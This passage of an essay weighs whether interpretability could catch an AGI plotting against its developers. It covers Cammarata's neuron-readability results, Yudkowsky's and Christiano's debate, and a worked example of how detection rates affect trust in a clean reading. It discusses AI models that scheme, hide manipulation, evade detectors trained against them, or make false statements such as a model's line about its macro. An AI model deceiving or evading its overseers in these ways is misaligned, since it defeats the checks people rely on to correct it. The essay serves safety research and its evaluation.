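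Both readings are partly right, because they concern different goals. The Google DeepMind team conceded that it could not see a way to complete reverse-engineering. But nobody needs to understand every part of an AGI to discover that it is plotting, so dropping that goal does not by itself concede Yudkowsky's point. The team's more worrying remark is that networks seem to contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team attributes the field's successes to the legible structure and says researchers have made little progress on the rest. Researchers with a partial understanding of a network would catch a plot that was part of the legible structure, but might miss one that wasn't.

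### The case that networks are already readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers made their work harder than necessary. They had concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, which they call superposition, so they trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before they studied the network. Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah and others at OpenAI and now works at the startup Goodfire, thinks they misread the evidence and could have studied the neurons directly. If he is right, interpretability will take less time than people thought.

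Cammarata started by going back to InceptionV1, the image model from *Zoom In*. Its best-known puzzle was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both have. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer. When Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer made sense.

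He thinks many neurons that seem confused started by detecting one thing and then extended to related things. In a language model, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched it develop might call the final neuron an arbitrary mixture and miss how its parts were related.

Cammarata's most striking figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats the two signs separately, as the neuron's "poles". From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

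The 1.7% and 90% figures, three years apart, measure different things, so they don't show how much the readable share rose. The audits looked at a different model with better tools, and they counted poles where the OpenAI project counted neurons. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two readable poles, though it might well have failed as a single neuron. The audits also counted each pole's main jobs, and that count depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and how broadly the auditor defines a job. Cammarata says much of this too. He regards the overall number as a rough pointer and included it because early reviewers felt lost without one.

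Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a more systematic study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised groups of neurons. To test how many neurons the model needs at any moment, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron fire and what used its output, and found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

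They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and briefly describe each one. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. These are much better tests than asking whether a label sounds plausible, because a wrong description would usually fail them. But random text is an easy comparison, and the descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that really did have several unrelated roles.

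The paper's result on sparsity has had one outside test. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (November 2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word-piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families compared this way, though by much less in some. Larger models may be proportionally sparser, but anyone who wants to follow everything they do has more neurons to examine. The study did not test the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to test it next.

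Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic advance, but others were critical. In the reporting summarised by *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it.

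Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not strictly contradict each other, because Cammarata is estimating how many poles have one main job, while Hilton is talking about how the whole model works. Someone could know the job of nearly every employee in a company and have no idea what its board was planning. The Goodfire results make it more likely that researchers can start from meaningful parts, which would save them a lot of time. They don't show how long it would take to work out a model's intentions from those parts.

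### Whether full understanding is still worth attempting

Four days after the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his personal view, he argues that partial methods are most likely to fail when people need them most. If a scheming model and an honest one behave alike, more behavioural tests may not separate them, but understanding the mechanism could. Gao compares this to using a proper debugger instead of guessing what is wrong with a program from scattered print statements. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

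Gao sees real progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the units that each produce one attention grid, and each head had 64 channels. His own group can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this by training new models with very few connections, and has not yet extended the method to existing models. He names an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, as the next target. He also admits that every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones.

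That is a long way from reading an AGI, and Gao gives no date by which the work might be finished. He says full understanding might not be possible. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that it was, because being certain of an answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that would make the answer wrong. Another thought interpretability could still work in time, since AGI might be more than a few years away and AI could do much of the research. This commenter used "promising" to describe an approach that might lead somewhere with 10 years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

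AI can already give some of that help. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used ran experiments on neurons and described what they found. If such agents can take over enough of the work, research that would take people ten years might be finished sooner. But a model that can run these experiments may also be able to run experiments for people who want to build AGI, so interpretability will catch up only if AI helps it more than it helps AGI development.

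## Whether reading an AI's intentions would be enough

Yudkowsky's remark about Olah implies that researchers at the leading company need to know whether their AGI is plotting to kill people, but he didn't think that finding out in time through interpretability would save anyone by itself. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. In point 25 he repeats his complaint about graphs of attention, and in point 26 he imagines that researchers have got past that problem. They can read a model that is still too weak to kill everyone, and they see that it is planning to. DeepMind refuses to run it, but two years later Facebook's AI lab destroys the world with its own system. In Yudkowsky's phrase, the discovery only lets people die "with more dignity".

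Yudkowsky assumed that five other developers would catch up with the first within two years. If the biggest developers all held back together, smaller ones would still catch up eventually. He therefore thought the first developer had to use its lead to stop everybody else, and that only a powerful AI could do this. His example was an AI powerful enough to destroy every GPU in the world (the type of chip used to train AI models), though he said he did not advocate this. A developer that has caught its only AGI plotting has no AI it could safely use to stop the others.

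He had made the same argument in the 2021 chat, when a participant suggested slowing every project by making the public afraid of AGI research. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would be for, "if we all die at the end". But in a preface to MIRI's transcript, he wrote that it is still better for the world to end a year later than immediately, because something unexpected might turn up in the meantime.

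### Turning a bad goal into a good one

The developer could use its lead to try to repair the AGI. But Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that isn't. Training rewards outward behaviour, and he knew of no general way to give a system a particular inner goal or to check that it has one. Good interpretability would make the check possible, but the developer would still not know how to give the system the intended goal.

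Yudkowsky also expected repairs to fail as the system became more intelligent. He predicted that if developers trained a young AGI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts, then scaled it up without retraining it, the AGI would work out that the answer is 4, because its general skill at arithmetic would override the special case. Similarly, developers might train a weak AGI not to manipulate people, and a stronger version might rediscover that manipulation helps it get things done, and see that hiding the manipulation is useful. A participant in the chat replied that designers would probably notice such faults while the system was still simple, and that a really useful system would need deeper corrections than a patch. Interpretability could show whether a correction was deep or superficial, but only in the model that researchers had examined.

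Developers could try to fix a model by training it with a penalty whenever the tool detects a bad thought. Yudkowsky warned that this partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Either change reduces the penalty, so developers couldn't tell from a drop in detections which had happened, and they would have weakened the tool they needed to find out. They can largely avoid this problem by using the tool only to check models, but then they need another way to fix them.

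*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* disputes the premise that training can't reach a model's goals. The post responds to Yudkowsky's 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless, in which he compared training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream. The post's author, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, thinks the comparison is misleading because evolution could shape only how people learn, while training acts directly on a model's values and thinking. On this view, developers can prevent bad goals by not rewarding bad actions. The author admits that this isn't easy, since developers often don't know exactly what their reward system favours.

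If that is right, finding a plot would help much more than Yudkowsky allowed, because developers could look for the rewards that produced it and train a new model without them. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale when NLA descriptions led it to the faulty data behind Claude's replies in Russian. A goal that came from many ordinary rewards would be much harder to trace.

### Christiano's objection

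Paul Christiano, whose foundational ideas Yudkowsky had called all wrong in the chat, replied to *AGI Ruin* the same month. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability" and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". Christiano said this applied both to how much researchers might come to understand and to what they might do with that understanding. He agreed that the problem seems hard and that many people are unreasonably optimistic about it, and said he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had claimed moderate rather than high confidence. As far as he could tell, Yudkowsky's position came mostly from general intuitions, which he found much less persuasive from someone who wasn't very familiar with the subject.

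Christiano's complaint is about overconfidence, and he does not predict that interpretability will succeed. He gives little argument for the complaint, and warns readers that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. He explains himself better when he discusses Yudkowsky's habit of objecting to one way of carrying out a project, such as using interpretability tools in training. The project succeeds if future researchers find any version that works, so a critic has to address the strongest version and ask whether its problems can be solved as people learn more. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky readily imagines future AIs finding clever ways to cause trouble, but not future people finding clever ways to stop them. This is a fair reply to the warning about training against a detector, which applies to only one use of the tool. It is a weaker reply to the argument about competitors,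 which applies however good the tool is.

The two also disagree about how much practice researchers will get. Yudkowsky expected AIs to start deliberately deceiving their developers only at a very high level of intelligence, and guessed that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after that. Christiano thought researchers could study deception in advance, and that the later problems would matter only if they solved it, in which case they could go on to study those too. If the NLA descriptions of Mythos Preview's false line about its macro are right, Christiano was closer on the timing, because that model was well short of superintelligence. Nobody knows yet whether lessons from such cases will apply to a much more intelligent system.

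### What a clean reading is worth

A tool that looks for plots will often find none, and the developers will then have to decide how much to trust that result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of plotting, and that the tool catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be plotting, and the tool would flag 90 of them and miss 10. Of the 900 honest models, it would flag 9 and clear 891. So the chance that a model is plotting would rise from 10% to 90/99, or about 91%, if the tool flagged it, and fall to 10/901, or about 1.1%, if the tool cleared it.

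Yudkowsky would not reject 1.1% for falling short of certainty. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could carry out the task he wanted. But the 1.1% depends on the share of plotters the tool catches, which may fall as models become more capable. The table shows how the 1.1% changes if that share falls and the other numbers stay the same.

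| Share of plotters caught | Chance of a plot after an alarm | Chance of a plot after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 15% | 63% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

An alarm from a fairly poor tool is still strong evidence if the tool rarely flags honest models, but a clean reading loses its value much sooner as the detection rate falls. At a detection rate of 15%, about how often Anthropic's auditors uncovered a planted motive with NLAs, a clean reading barely changes the original 10%. At 1%, the tool flags plotters no more often than honest models, so its readings are not evidence either way.

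A more capable model could be harder to read because it may use concepts that people don't have, as Yudkowsky expected, or do more of its thinking without words. An agent that takes notes may also keep part of a plan outside the network. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He thought keeping up would take new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability.

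The developers might not notice that their tool had got worse. To measure how many plotters it catches, they need models they know are plotting, so they have to test it on weaker models or on ones they have planted a motive in. If it catches 90% of those but only 15% of real plotters at the new level, they will report a risk of 1.1% when the true figure is 8.7%. And if more capable models are also more likely to plot, the starting figure of 10% was too low.

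In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025), Neel Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe, because researchers can't easily prove that they haven't missed something. He doubts that current lines of research, including behavioural tests, will produce highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He excludes what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover, which he does not feel able to predict.

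One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation yet accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, and the invented example shows how that could help. Suppose the developers add a behavioural test with the same error rates as the tool. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, only 1 of the 100 plotters will pass both, and an AGI that passes both has about a 0.1% chance of being a plotter. If both methods miss the same 10 plotters, the second clean result adds almost nothing. An AGI trying to deceive its developers would try to fool both, so the real benefit is probably somewhere in between.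 Nanda also points out that safeguards too weak for a superintelligence may still help with the dangerous systems that come before it.

### Whether a plot would persuade anyone to stop

Clear evidence that an AI is plotting might persuade competitors to stop, though Yudkowsky assumes in his argument about them that they carry on. Amodei has argued that it is hard to rally support for tackling these risks partly because nobody can look inside a model and catch it thinking deceitful thoughts. Christiano lists several ways that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger without any one of them having to do something as drastic as destroying the world's GPUs, and one is to demonstrate the danger convincingly.

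Yudkowsky's hopes now depend on persuasion much more than they did in 2021. In the chat he said he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, but "Earth was never going to go down that route". By 2023 he was publicly calling for a worldwide halt. He did not expect a few years to be enough to solve alignment, and hoped people could use the time to make themselves more intelligent. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's online resources for the book include a draft treaty. Soares argued in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast interview with Jon Bateman, that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence.

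Yudkowsky's view of interpretability has changed less. In the book's online supplement, he and Soares call themselves fans of the field and say they would still advocate spending a billion dollars on it, as they urged a major foundation to do a decade ago. They guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be, and they still hold that being able to read an AI's mind doesn't let anyone shape it as they want. But Yudkowsky's support for a treaty weakens his 2022 argument, because if a treaty could stop every developer, catching an AGI in a plot would be about the best reason to sign it.

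MIRI's supplement casts doubt on whether warnings work like that. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate had fitted sensors to monitor the hull. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that monitoring was not enough, because the hull could fail within milliseconds, and the company fired him. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody treated this as an emergency, and the submersible made a few more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

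A plan to kill people, written out in English, would be harder to ignore than a change in hull strain, but so far the tools have produced evidence more like the strain. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic trusted that evidence less than the model's own words. Nobody had caught Mythos 5 plotting to kill anyone, so the case doesn't show how a company would react to such a plan. It does suggest that even a model's developer would hesitate to act on activations alone.

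Outsiders would probably hesitate more. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others they had found a deceptive AI without evidence from its behaviour. But a capable AI that was plotting might not give any such evidence. In the Bankless interview (*Full Transcript*), Yudkowsky said that a smart AI "doesn't announce itself". Researchers could use what they read as a lead, and build a test that gives the model a chance to carry out the plan they suspect. If the model did not recognise the test and acted on the plan, governments might believe a recording of that sooner than a paragraph from a verbalizer.

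Good evidence might not be enough either. Christiano, who is far more hopeful than Yudkowsky about the technical problem, thinks there is a good chance the world would respond to an acknowledged danger "in a totally unproductive way". In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a challenge like this, and COVID-19 made him less confident.

A competitor might suspect the leader of inventing a danger to protect its lead, and it could reasonably argue that a plot in the leader's AGI doesn't prove there is one in the competitor's. The leader could share the tool so the competitor could check its own model. But if the tool found no plot, the competitor would take that as permission to carry on, even if the tool would have missed most plots in a model that capable.
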